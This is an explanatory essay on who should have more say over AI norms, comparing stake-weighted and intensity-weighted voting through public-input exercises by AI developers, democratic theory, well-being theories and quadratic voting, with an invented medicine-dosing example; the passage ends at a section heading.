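# Who should have more say over AI behavior: those with most at stake or those who care most?

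## The question and a worked example

A norm on AI behavior is a rule about what an AI system should do, such as when it should refuse a request, add a warning or give advice. Assistants like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude follow many such norms, and people disagree about what they should be. People also differ in how much a norm affects their lives and how much they care about it, and those with the most to gain or lose are often not those who care most. If a group has to settle on a norm together, should having more at stake or caring more earn someone extra voice, meaning more influence on the decision than an equal share, such as a heavier vote? Political philosophers have argued for decades about the same question in towns, states and firms.

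### How companies set the norms

For now, the companies that build the models write the norms. OpenAI publishes its norms as the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on the text or propose changes, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. A small set of hard rules, such as the refusal to help someone make a bomb, binds every user and developer. Most of the other rules are defaults that apply until a user or developer asks for something else. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers the company's general-access models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critical law-review essay, finds that the constitution explicitly gives Anthropic the decision, ahead of the businesses that build on Claude and the people who use it.

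A text like this shapes behavior through training. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic introduced. The model first learns from answers revised to fit the constitution. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which the feedback on each answer is based on the constitution instead of people's ratings.

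Developers also train models directly on human judgments. Annotators compare two answers to a prompt and pick the better one, and a scoring model learns to predict their picks. This is a kind of measurement when annotators agree, but when they disagree over values, some of them have to lose. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training then amounts to a voting rule. With unlimited data and no limits on the scoring model, the most common method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does, by how often each answer would beat a randomly drawn rival. The method treats annotators as interchangeable. A label records which answer someone preferred, but not whether they would ever need the answer or how strongly they preferred it.

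Letting users choose their own settings works well enough for tone, but it doesn't settle the hard rules, and defaults still apply to everyone who never thinks to change them. According to OpenAI, more capable models won't work out the right norms on their own either, because intelligence alone doesn't tell anyone how to trade one value against another. Many people who disagree about a rule are therefore still subject to the same one, which makes the choice collective whether or not anyone votes.

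### Whom developers have asked, and how they counted

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited members of the American public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team recruited 1,002 US adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's and one with Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested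 and did about as well at language and math, so the choice of constitution made some difference to behavior.

Everyone counted equally at the voting stage, but not when the researchers chose the winning statements. Huang and colleagues stress that "every participant has an equal ability to express their views and vote", and the ballot did not record strength of feeling, so a mild "agree" looked the same as a fervent one. To choose the winners, the researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the rate of agreement in one group by the rate in the other. The cut-off came out at 0.723. Suppose the groups had 800 and 200 people, and a statement won over 80% of the large group and 40% of the small one. It would have 72% support overall but would fail because its score would be only 0.32.

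So at that step the groups counted equally, and each member of the smaller group had more influence than each member of the larger. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of rule by the majority. That description fits the voting better than the selection, because Huang and colleagues chose their formula partly to guard against a tyranny of the majority. But the minority it protects is a set of people who vote alike. The formula has no term for how much a norm would affect someone or how much they care.

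Two years later, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is disputable. The researchers had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The researchers turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. Participants had only an advisory role, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt, defer or set aside. OpenAI describes no weighting of participants by what they had at stake.

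The same survey also measured how much participants cared, which the rankings could not show. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explain that participants rated criteria for a good answer from -10 to 10, for instance that a reply about universal basic income should present arguments on both sides. The sign meant "do this" or "avoid this", and the size showed how much the participant cared. In the fuller version of the dataset, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If sixteen people rate a criterion at 5 on average, its weight is 10 (5 × 2). Nobody else saw the criteria that participants wrote in, so one participant who writes a new criterion and rates it 10 gives it the same weight (10 × 1). Strong feeling could therefore make up for a large difference in numbers. Hitzig and colleagues present the scores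 as a diagnostic and not as policy, and they acknowledge that some ways of aggregating ratings favor a consensus while others favor the strongly held views of a few.

The newest comparable exercise, from November 2026, is a Google DeepMind experiment in which 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). Participants tried three procedures: joining a discussion with four AI agents playing other people, having an AI agent interview them and speak on their behalf, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves, but having an agent speak for them closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

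Each agent sent one message per round, but some had more influence than others. In 5,947 further deliberations among agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues randomly varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to the one each simulated person had wanted. Agents got more of what they wanted when they were instructed to write at length, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers, and when they spoke later. Influence also depended on the underlying model, with agents running on Claude Opus 5 having the most and those running on Mistral Large the least. Nobody decided to give the more influential agents extra say, and their advantage has no obvious connection with anyone's need. The exercise was research and did not change the norms of any product that people use.

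Other consultations have had broader aims. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* brought together a representative sample of 503 people from India and the United States to deliberate about how AI agents should be used. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, far more people than the others did, but the findings it announced concern people's hopes and fears about AI, not rules for Claude.

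### Proportional to what?

None of these organizers describes giving more weight to participants who had more to gain or lose. Two principles from democratic theory are relevant to whether they should have.

The all-affected principle is the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. A person's interests are the things that make their life go better or worse. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, note a precursor in the Codex of Justinian, a Roman legal collection, and a modern version by the political scientist Robert Dahl, who applied it to governments. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he immediately listed some worries. The same city might need one electorate for schools and another for zoning. People who pay more tax might claim a greater say. And a friend from Latin America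 had suggested to him, only half joking, that people in the friend's country should take part in US elections because those elections matter so much to it.

Beltoft and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI. Using Denmark as their example, they argue that an AI constitution is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion, and that representatives of all those people should therefore help to shape it. Their proposal has so far had only a simulated trial, but it sets a demanding standard for the exercises above. The 2023 screening excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, even though their doctor, employer or landlord may use it every day. OpenAI's survey required English, which excluded a much larger part of the world.

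Fung and Gray set out two ways to decide how much say each person gets. Everyone whom a decision affects beyond some threshold could get one equal vote, or a person's influence could grow with the size of the effect on them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, a philosopher and an economist, defend the second in *Democracy and Proportionality*: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is roughly how much better or worse their interests fare under one option than under another. On this proportionality principle, equal votes are right when stakes are about equal, and a person with no stake gets no formal vote.

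A rule of the same form could use intensity instead of stake, where intensity is how strongly a person prefers one option to another, whatever the reason. That rule would favor different people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this substitution, at least for the typical cases they discuss. They hold that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to justify additional power. The CoVal scores are closer to the intensity rule than to the stake rule.

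Either way, the measure covers only how much an option matters to someone, not which option that person favors. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider the objection that anyone who knew all the stakes could skip the vote and announce the best decision. They use this distinction to reply that someone can know roughly how much a decision matters to a group of people without knowing which option they would favor, so the group still has to vote.

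### The dosing example

Suppose 100 people must decide, Yes or No, whether an assistant may explain how to adjust the dose of a prescribed medicine. If they choose No, it may only refer people to a doctor. The same rule will apply to everybody.

| Group | People | Stake (each) | Intensity (each) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without a specialist nearby | 10 | 9 | 3 | Yes |
| Campaigners | 15 | 1 | 9 | No |
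| Other users | 75 | 1 | 1 | 35 Yes, 40 No |

The scores are invented to show the arithmetic, not to estimate how real patients or campaigners think. The patients have a lot at stake in the norm but only a moderate preference about it. The group's decision will change little in the campaigners' own lives, but they feel strongly that the assistant should leave dosing to doctors. Most of the other users barely care.

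With one vote each, No wins by 55 to 45.

Weighting each vote by intensity gives No a much bigger win, 175 to 65. The campaigners supply 135 of the 175 (15 × 9), and the patients only 30 of the 65 (10 × 3). Weighting by stake reverses the outcome, and Yes wins 125 to 55. The patients now supply 90 of the 125 (10 × 9), and the campaigners 15 of the 55 (15 × 1).

Under intensity weights, the patients would lose even if they cared as much as the campaigners do. If each patient's intensity rose from 3 to 9, No would still win by 175 to 125, because there are fifteen campaigners and only ten patients, and the other users lean slightly towards No. Each patient would need an intensity of 14 just to tie, more than 50% higher than a campaigner's. The result under stake weights is much less sensitive to the exact scores. With everyone else's stake at 1, Yes wins as long as each patient's stake is above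 2, so the 9 assigned to patients could be much too high without changing the result.

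## What it means to have a stake in a decision

In the dosing example, a patient's stake of 9 is the difference between how well their life would go under a Yes and under a No. Someone whose life would go equally badly either way has no stake in the choice, however much they need help.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes in terms of interests, by which they mean a person's flourishing in general. Money is only a part of this, and flourishing isn't limited to what people prefer or feel. They therefore say that strong feeling alone entitles nobody to extra power.

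They also give the definition as a formula. Let I(x) be a score for how well a person's interests fare under option x. The person's stake in the choice between x and y is |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, where f is a function that can make a given change count for more when the person is badly off. If f leaves the scores as they are, the stake is the gap between them, as in the dosing example. If f takes the square root, someone who would rise from 1 to 4 has the same stake as someone who would rise from 81 to 100, because both square roots go up by 1. The size of a stake can therefore depend on a judgment about justice as well as on how much a person's interests change.

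*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby 2020) argues that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view gives too much weight to how badly off people are. In its example, A's life plans depend crucially on a decision, while B's barely depend on it, but B is slightly worse off than justice requires. The paper claims that their view wrongly gives B the larger stake. But the formula doesn't have that result in any ordinary case. Suppose A would fall from 100 to 90 and B from 81 to 80. If we measure each stake as the difference between the square roots, A's is about 0.51 and B's about 0.06. Only an extreme priority for the worse-off would reverse the order. Brighouse and Fleurbaey do allow any finite degree of priority, so the objection has some force against the most extreme versions of their view.

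### Two options at a time

The formula compares two options, so a group choosing among three has to work out each person's stake separately for each pair. Suppose someone proposes a compromise in which the assistant explains dosing only after a long warning. A patient's life might score 10 with the plain explanation, 9 with the compromise and 1 with referral to a doctor. The patient has a stake of 9 in explanation against referral, 8 in the compromise against referral, and only 1 in explanation against the compromise. The average, 6, would be wrong for all three votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that splitting every issue into pairs may be tedious, and they offer their principle as a guideline that groups can apply roughly.

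The vertical bars in the formula remove the plus or minus sign, so a stake has a size but no direction. A patient likely to misread the assistant's explanation and take too much could have a stake of 9, the same as the other patients, but would have good reason to vote No.

People can work out the stakes of a decision before they know which option will win. The philosopher Robert Goodin objected that a group can't tell whom a decision affects until it has made the decision, so it can't use the effects to settle who votes. Angell (2019), in *A Life Plan Principle of Voting Rights*, replies that it is enough to know that a person's interests depend on the choice.

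The list of options does matter, though. Angell (*Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, 2024) says that people have a stake if at least one option would help or harm them relative to the status quo. This usually agrees with the pairwise definition, but not always. If a company is certain to replace its current rule with one of two new ones, and both would help a patient equally, the patient has a stake on Angell's definition but not on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's.

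Angell also discusses a minority that both major parties ignore. Its members seem to have no stake in the election, because their lives will go equally well whoever wins. One remedy is to measure their stake by comparing the parties' programs with options that nobody put on the ballot, or with what the minority is morally entitled to. Speakers of a language that an assistant handles badly could be in the same position if none of the proposed norms would change that. Under the pairwise definition, whoever writes the list of options also determines who has a stake.

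### Two meanings of "objective"

The claim that stakes are objective and intensity is subjective is ambiguous, because "objective" can mean either that something doesn't depend on the person's attitudes or that other people can assess it.

Whether others can assess a person's stake is a separate question from whether that stake depends on the person's attitudes. What a person wants depends entirely on attitudes, yet others can often find it out by asking or by watching what the person chooses. Conversely, if understanding the world is good for people whether or not they want it, outsiders may still struggle to tell how much of it someone has. A group that weights votes by stake needs stakes that someone can assess, at least roughly. Whether stakes are also independent of attitudes depends on what makes a life go well.

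### Three theories of what is good for a person

Philosophers call what is good for a person their well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from moral goodness. Giving to charity may be morally good and good for the recipients, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. We can also ask whether winning a vote is good for the people who campaigned for it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, classified theories of well-being as hedonistic, desire-fulfilment or objective-list, and most philosophers still use these categories.

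For hedonists, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known hedonist, measured an experience mainly by how long it lasts and how intense it feels, which is different from how strongly someone prefers it. A patient who would spend weeks in avoidable pain under a referral rule has a large stake in it, even if they have never thought about it. A campaigner who passionately wants a No vote has no stake if their experiences would be the same either way. Strong feeling can still create a stake, because if losing the vote would make the campaigner miserable for a month, that month counts. How much it counts depends on the misery rather than the strength of the preference, and some people get over defeats quickly.

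Desire theories are a bigger threat to the distinction. According to the simplest version, a person's life goes better when they get what they want, even if they never learn of it. Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on this view, fulfilling a stronger desire brings a greater benefit. The campaigners badly want assistants to leave dosing to doctors, so a No would be very good for them, and their stake would be much higher than 1. The scores in the dosing example therefore depend on this theory being false. But even if it were true, the patients' stakes would not drop to match their mild preference about the rule, because they also want to be free of pain and to keep working, and the rule affects whether they can.

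Heathwood reviews the usual problems with the simple desire theory, and most of the solutions again separate how much someone has at stake from how strongly they care. Suppose someone wants snow in the mountains only for a ski trip, then has to cancel. The snow falls but does them no good. Desire theorists usually respond by counting only what people want for its own sake. On that view, a decision against dosing advice would not in itself benefit a campaigner who opposes such advice only as a means of preventing overdoses.

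Heathwood also describes someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that they have developed a severe cherry allergy. The standard response is to count what people would want if they knew all the facts. Heathwood instead counts all of their actual desires, including the later desire not to feel sick. On both views, a person can strongly prefer the option that is worse for them.

What a person would want if fully informed may not be good for them as they are. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that a fully educated Griffin might want caviar, but that giving it to the actual Griffin would not benefit him. Some theorists therefore ask what an informed version of a person would want for the actual, uninformed one. For example, an expert version of a patient might want technical dosing tables for themselves but choose plain instructions for the actual patient. However, the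 informed version might despise the actual person and wish them ill. Requiring the informed version to want what is good for the person would make the definition circular, since it is supposed to define what is good for them.

The amendment that matters most for the campaigners concerns remote desires. The philosopher L. W. Sumner doubts that fulfilling a person's desire can benefit them if it happens too far away to have any discernible effect on them. Most of what the campaigners want concerns strangers' conversations with an assistant. If remote desires don't count, their stake drops back towards 1.

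On objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. According to *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025), the list typically includes knowledge, love and friendship, and may include pleasure and satisfied preferences. Heathwood takes from John Rawls the example of a talented person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass. A desire theorist can insist that this person's life is going well if the counting is going well. If an objective list leaves out satisfied preferences, the person has very little at stake in a rule about access to lawns, however strongly they care. Adding satisfied preferences to the list makes the strength of their desire matter again, but those preferences are only one item among several.

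A drawback of this independence is that something could be good for a person who will never see any point in it. Peter Railton, whom Heathwood quotes, thinks what is good for people must connect with what they would find attractive if they were rational and aware.

The theories largely agree about the patients in the dosing example. If the assistant's explanations are sound, a better dose means less pain, more fulfilled desires and better health. The theories disagree much more about the campaigners, whose stake could be almost nothing or among the largest in the group, depending on the theory. Giving people like them a low stake score therefore favors some theories over others.

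### A person's own aims and the facts

A middle position is that people decide what their aims are, and the facts determine how much a decision helps or hinders those aims. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow for this position when they observe that in many theories of justice, a person's interests depend substantially on that person's own view of what is important.

One detailed account of having a stake is Angell's "life plan principle," which gives people a vote on a decision if it will actually affect their central, freely chosen plans or prevent them from forming or revising such plans. Losing access to education would qualify, but losing one brand of ice cream normally would not, however much someone likes it. Angell imagines Britain switching to driving on the right and making everyone scrap their old cars. Most drivers could carry on much as before, but people who have built their lives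 around veteran cars could not. Similarly, a tourist has no claim to vote on whether Norway closes its borders to travelers, but a German who spends more and more of the year in the Lofoten islands eventually gains one.

Angell takes no position on whether people's votes should count for more when a decision affects them more. But the idea extends easily to the size of a stake, which would depend on how central a plan is to someone's life and how much the decision disrupts it. Suppose a patient wants above all to keep working. The patient is the authority on that aim, but they could be wrong about whether the referral rule would make them miss working days. So a patient can have an intensity of 3 and a stake of 9, even when the stake is judged by their own values. The plans must also be freely chosen from a decent range of options, which may rule out some adaptive preferences, those that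 people have scaled down to fit what they believe is available.

The campaigners are hard to classify here too. Angell sets few limits on the content of a plan, so someone who has made medical safety their life's work may well have a central plan that the norm affects. One could reply that a Yes would leave them as free to campaign as before, but this works only if their plan is just to campaign, rather than to win.

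### Where the two notions get mixed

The middle position makes part of a stake depend on what matters to the person, and writers on the subject often shift from discussing stakes to discussing intensity without noticing. Angell and Huseby say that measuring how much a decision affects someone requires knowing three things: how many of the person's interests it affects, how important those interests are to the person, and how much it affects those interests. They call the second "intensity". They set aside the complexity this creates and give no formula for combining the three.

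The simplest formula would multiply the importance of each interest by the extent to which the decision affects it, then add up the results. Say a patient gives health an importance of 10 and work an importance of 5, and the dosing norm affects health to an extent of 0.7 and work to an extent of 0.4. The patient's total is 9 (10 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.4). A campaigner may also give health an importance of 10, but if the norm affects the campaigner's own health only to an extent of 0.1, the total is 1.

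Importance here applies to an interest, such as health, rather than an option, such as Yes. A patient can therefore value health at 10 and still have only a mild preference about a rule whose consequences they haven't thought through. But the campaigner's score changes if "keeping assistants out of medicine" counts as an interest in its own right. If they give it an importance of 10 and a No would satisfy it completely, their score rises from 1 to 11, though nothing in their life has changed. A rule that gave extra votes for intensity would then count the same feeling twice.

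Two everyday cases from Angell show how easily this happens. In "Friday Night", five friends choose a film, and afterwards two of them order takeaway with their babysitters. Everyone's preferences are about equally intense. Angell's intuition is that there should be separate votes on the film and the food, with an equal say for everyone who will watch or eat. "Saturday Night" is the same except that two preferences are more intense. Annie tends to have nightmares for a couple of days after romantic comedies, and Donnie, who grew up in an Italian household, is fed up with Italian food. Angell now thinks Annie should have more say over the film and Donnie over the food, and explains this by their higher stakes.

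But nightmares are a harm, and Annie would have them even if she didn't much mind which film the group chose. Because her preference and her stake rise together, we can't tell from this case which of them justifies giving her extra say. We would need to compare one Annie who has nightmares but doesn't mind them with another who has no nightmares but hates romantic comedies. Donnie is closer to the second, because being fed up with a cuisine is mostly a matter of preference, though he would presumably enjoy his dinner less. In a footnote, Angell imagines a case much more clearly about stakes, in which Donnie would have a severe allergic reaction to Italian food, and suggests that he might then deserve a veto.

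Even Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who keep the two notions apart, write that stakes measure the "intensity" of a person's interests. They mean size.

### One norm or a whole constitution

So far we have considered a decision about a single norm. A company that writes a constitution for its models decides on many norms at once, and a person with little at stake in one may have a lot at stake in another. Here are three invented people and their stakes in three invented norms.

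| Norm | Patient | Tenant | Job applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining medicine doses | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Advising on eviction notices | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Ranking job applications | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 11 |

On each of the three norms, a different person has nine times as much at stake as either of the others, but each person's total stake across the norms is the same.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends equal votes in modern states on similar grounds. He calls a society a common world when nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. Christiano (2011) writes in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that people in such a society have "reasonably equal stakes in how the society develops overall". He thinks many states come close, because people's lives depend so heavily on the same laws, courts, schools and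 public services. He treats the common world as an ideal type with fuzzy edges, and guesses that in many societies it fits 80 to 90% of the population. People could also have equal stakes for other reasons, without living in a common world.

The claim is about all the issues combined. Stakes may still be unequal on any one issue, and people may lose the votes that matter most to them. The patient in the table, for example, could lose on dosing and win on the other two norms. So Christiano's argument supports equal votes on a whole constitution better than it supports equal votes on the dosing norm alone.

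It is unclear whether an AI constitution is broad enough. *Global Democracy* (2019), a textbook case study from Oxford University Press, applies the same test to international institutions and argues that they probably do not pass. World trade, for example, accounts for about 10 to 15% of some economies and 60 to 70% of others. The case study argues that giving two people an equal say over a set of issues fails to treat them as equals if one of them depends far more on those issues.

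An AI constitution seems closer to a trade body than to a state in this respect. It covers many subjects, but some people depend on an assistant for medical, legal and work questions while others hardly use one. The totals in the table are equal only because each person has exactly one norm that matters a lot to them. Someone who is a patient, a tenant and a job applicant would have a total of 27, and someone who is none of these would have 3.

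Angell grants Christiano's premise about connected interests but points out that people live with a decision for different lengths of time. A voter who dies a year after an election has less at stake in it than one who lives through the parliament's whole term. Because each parliament's decisions make some later ones difficult to reverse, Angell thinks the difference extends well beyond one term, so younger voters have more at stake. How long an AI constitution affects someone can depend on more than how long they live. A patient who will rely on an assistant for years has more at stake in its rules than someone who is about to stop using it, unless that person's doctor or employer keeps using it.

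## What it means to care strongly about a decision

Much of the modern debate about intensity, or how strongly people prefer one option to another, goes back to a puzzle in Robert Dahl's *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). Suppose a bare majority slightly prefers one option, while a minority almost as large desperately wants the other. Should the majority still get its way?

*Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) gives a numerical example. A town is voting on a park that 10,000 residents value at $100 each, while 11,000 residents would each lose the equivalent of $2. A majority vote blocks the park, although its supporters would gain $1,000,000 in total and its opponents would lose only $22,000.

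Dahl doubted that anyone would defend majority rule in every such case, but he saw no practical alternative. According to Casella and Sanchez's *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, this was partly because it is hard to observe how strongly people feel, and hard to tell when a minority is intense enough, and a majority indifferent enough, to justify an exception. According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, he argued that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the US Senate solves the problem. Small states get extra weight in the Senate whether or not their residents feel strongly. Ordinary elections may do a little better. Hill's *Frustrated Majorities* argues that candidates sometimes side with an intense minority because they can be surer of winning its votes.

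Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, illustrate the problem with a dinner party where two couples are deciding whether to play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music or sit and chat. Three of them don't much mind. Mr. Smith is tired, has listened to chamber music all afternoon and "cares enormously" that they just chat. Some theorists find it obvious that he should have his way, both for fairness and to avoid a quarrel. Kendall and Carey are less sure. They complain that Dahl justifies departing from majority rule only by appealing to stability, not ethics, and they deny that intense preferences should win just because they are intense. They are largely concerned with cooperation, since people who lose on something they feel strongly about may take part only grudgingly afterwards.

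The dinner party is also a poor test of intensity alone, because Mr. Smith has more at stake as well. He would have a worse evening than the others if he had to play bridge, just as Annie had more at stake because romantic comedies gave her nightmares.

### Emotion, want and sacrifice

Caring enormously about a decision can mean several things. In 1969, the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor published a paper on ambiguities in the concept of intensity.

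Caring strongly about a decision can mean feeling a strong emotion about it. The assembly in ancient Sparta voted by shouting, and Posner and Weyl describe how men shut in a nearby house, unable to see the crowd, judged how loud each shout was. A passionate minority could outshout a lukewarm majority. But emotion is an unreliable guide to how strongly someone prefers an outcome. Someone may be furious about how a campaign was run without much minding who wins. A patient may be calm and still want a Yes on dosing more than anything else on the ballot.

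Caring strongly can also mean strongly preferring one option to the other, which is what the intensity scores in the dosing example represent. The preference may come from self-interest, taste, habit or moral conviction.

Finally, caring strongly about a decision can mean being willing to give up a lot to get your way. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) base their definition on this in *Who cares?*. They give each person a number between -1 and 1 for a proposed reform. The sign shows whether the person is for or against it, and the distance from zero is the person's preference intensity. The greater the distance, the more likely the person is to make sacrifices to influence the outcome, for example by donating or protesting.

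This definition has the advantage that other people can observe sacrifices. But people sometimes make sacrifices for things they don't want. Kendall and Carey describe a man with his pay in his hand who wants above all to disappear and start a new life, but goes home to his family out of duty. They think insisting that he must "prefer" going home distorts ordinary language. People can also want something strongly without making sacrifices for it. A patient with two jobs and no savings may badly want a company to change its rules, but never write to it or donate to a campaign.

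Caring about an issue is different from preferring one side of it. Psychologists distinguish how much someone likes or dislikes a thing from how important that attitude is to them. A doctor might care a great deal about the dosing norm, considering it one of the most important questions in medicine, and still be almost evenly torn between Yes and No.

### Asking people and making them choose

The simplest way to measure intensity is to ask people how much they care. But they give up nothing by claiming to care strongly, and on a rating scale they can give everything the top score. Cavaillé and colleagues add that on partisan issues some people choose "a great deal" mainly because supporters of their party are expected to. Researchers have looked for other signs of intensity, and *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons* (Gerasimou, 2019) mentions response times and willingness to pay.

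Cavaillé and colleagues tested whether forcing people to choose between issues works better. They asked 3,551 US adults about ten policies, including gun control and a $15 minimum wage, and randomly assigned each person to one of three methods. The first group rated how strongly they favored or opposed each policy. The second also rated how important each issue was to them personally. The third received 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies. One vote on a policy took 1 credit, two votes took 4 and three took 9.

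The researchers then let every participant promise part of a possible $100 lottery prize to a group on either side of the gun or immigration debate. Four months later, some could write to their senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage. Answers under all three methods helped predict what people did, and credits improved on plain ratings most consistently. In the later round, the link between answers and behavior was at least twice as strong with credits as with plain ratings, while adding the importance question strengthened it by at most half. But that round was smaller, and the difference between credits and importance ratings could have been due to chance. The credit method also had a higher dropout rate, 6% against 1%.

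The experiment tested each method against donations and letters, so its results are most informative about willingness to sacrifice. They can't show which method would best measure the wishes of the patient with two jobs.

### Why comparing people needs a common scale

Richard Jeffrey's *Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1974) begins with two children choosing between soups. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive. His sister Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to chowder. Both accept that Adam's preference is stronger, and most people make comparisons like this every day.

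Comparing how strongly two people care is much harder when we have only their choices to go on. Suppose we score Adam's liking for chowder at 9 and for tomato soup at 1, and Eve's at 4 and 6. The gap is 8 for Adam and 2 for Eve. If we multiply both of Eve's scores by 10, they still fit all her choices, including choices between gambles, because her options keep the same order and the same relative distances. But the gap between her scores is now 20, more than twice Adam's. We can't determine from Eve's choices which set of her scores to compare with Adam's.

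In *A Postscript to Professor Dahl's “Preface”*, Morgan (1957) described as "peculiar" Dahl's doubts about how anyone could know the intensity of people's preferences. On a related point, Morgan remarked that no evidence will convince people with a headache that their head doesn't ache. Even if so, two people can both be certain that they have headaches without knowing whose is worse.

The intensity scores in the dosing example can be compared only if everyone uses the same scale. If campaigners tend to give everything higher numbers than patients do, a campaigner's 9 could reflect a preference no stronger than a patient's 3. Casella and Sanchez concede that the problem of comparing people "has no fully satisfactory answer", but they have some sympathy for Dahl's practical view that we can and must "guess intelligently" about such things.

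A voting system can't rely on guesses about how strongly each voter cares, so it needs a common unit. Money is one candidate, although a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Another is a fixed allowance of points that is equal for everyone. Some versions of quadratic voting use money and others use points, and the two kinds measure different things.

### How quadratic voting turns intensity into votes

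In the money version, which Posner and Weyl propose for democratic politics, people can buy as many votes as they like on a proposal, but v votes cost v² dollars. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100. The government then returns the money to all voters in equal shares.

Suppose winning is worth u dollars to a voter, and each vote they buy raises their side's chance of winning by p. Buying v votes brings an expected gain of puv dollars and costs v² dollars. Each additional vote is worth pu and costs about 2v, so the voter should stop when the two are equal, at v = pu/2. Someone who values winning twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes, and the side that values winning more in total buys more votes.

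Posner and Weyl illustrate this with a group of thirty people. Ten are like Anne and would gain $1,600 from a project, ten like Bruce would lose $800, and ten like Carla would lose $400. Everyone thinks one vote has a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the result. Anne buys 8 votes for $64, Bruce buys 4 for $16, and Carla buys 2 for $4. The project passes by 80 votes to 60, although twenty of the thirty oppose it, and everyone gets $28 back.

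The price has to rise with each additional vote. Posner and Weyl also consider a system in which every vote costs $1. If each vote has a 1% chance of making the difference, someone who would gain $1,000 from a project values a vote at $10 and keeps buying. Someone who would lose $50 values a vote at 50 cents and buys none. Twenty-one such opponents would lose $1,050 between them, more than the supporter would gain, but the supporter wins because the opponents don't vote. If prices were quadratic and people could buy fractions of a vote, the supporter would buy 5 votes and each opponent a quarter of a vote, so the opponents would win by 5.25 to 5.

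In the dosing example, the patients would still lose. If we treat the intensity scores as amounts of money, everyone buys votes in proportion to their score, so No wins by 175 to 65, the same ratio as under intensity weights.

The calculation assumes that all voters think they have the same chance of changing the result. In a small group, someone with unusually strong preferences may know that a tie is more or less likely than the others think, and so buy too many or too few votes. Posner and Weyl report simulations in which a few dozen voters were almost always enough to avoid the problem.

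### What equal credits leave out

The other version gives everyone the same number of credits to spend across several issues, as in the experiment by Cavaillé and colleagues. This prevents rich people from buying more votes, but it also removes information about how strongly people care overall.

A voter with 100 credits to spend on two issues will buy votes in proportion to how much they value each outcome, if they want to do as well as possible and think every vote on either issue is equally likely to matter. Casella and Sanchez derive the general formula. With 100 credits, the number of votes on an issue is 10 times its value to the voter, divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of all that voter's values.

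| Value of issue A | Value of issue B | Votes on A | Votes on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 10 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The first two voters cast identical votes, although the second cares ten times as much about both issues. The third voter barely cares about issue A and not at all about issue B, but casts slightly more votes on A than the second voter, who cares 30 times as much about it.

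This would affect a vote on a whole AI constitution. Someone who cares deeply about the norms on medicine doses, eviction notices and job applications, and assigns each a value of 9, would cast about 5.8 votes on each. Someone with a mild opinion about medicine doses and no opinion on the other two could cast 10 votes on the medicine norm.

Casella and Sanchez point out that the problem disappears if everyone's values add up to about the same total, which is more plausible when there are very many issues. This resembles Christiano's claim that people in a common world have roughly equal stakes overall, but it is about how much people care. One could also accept the limit as fair, on the grounds that nobody should have more total influence just because they care more about everything. But then the number of votes someone casts on a norm shows only how much that person cares about it compared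 with their other concerns.

### From stronger interests to stronger preferences

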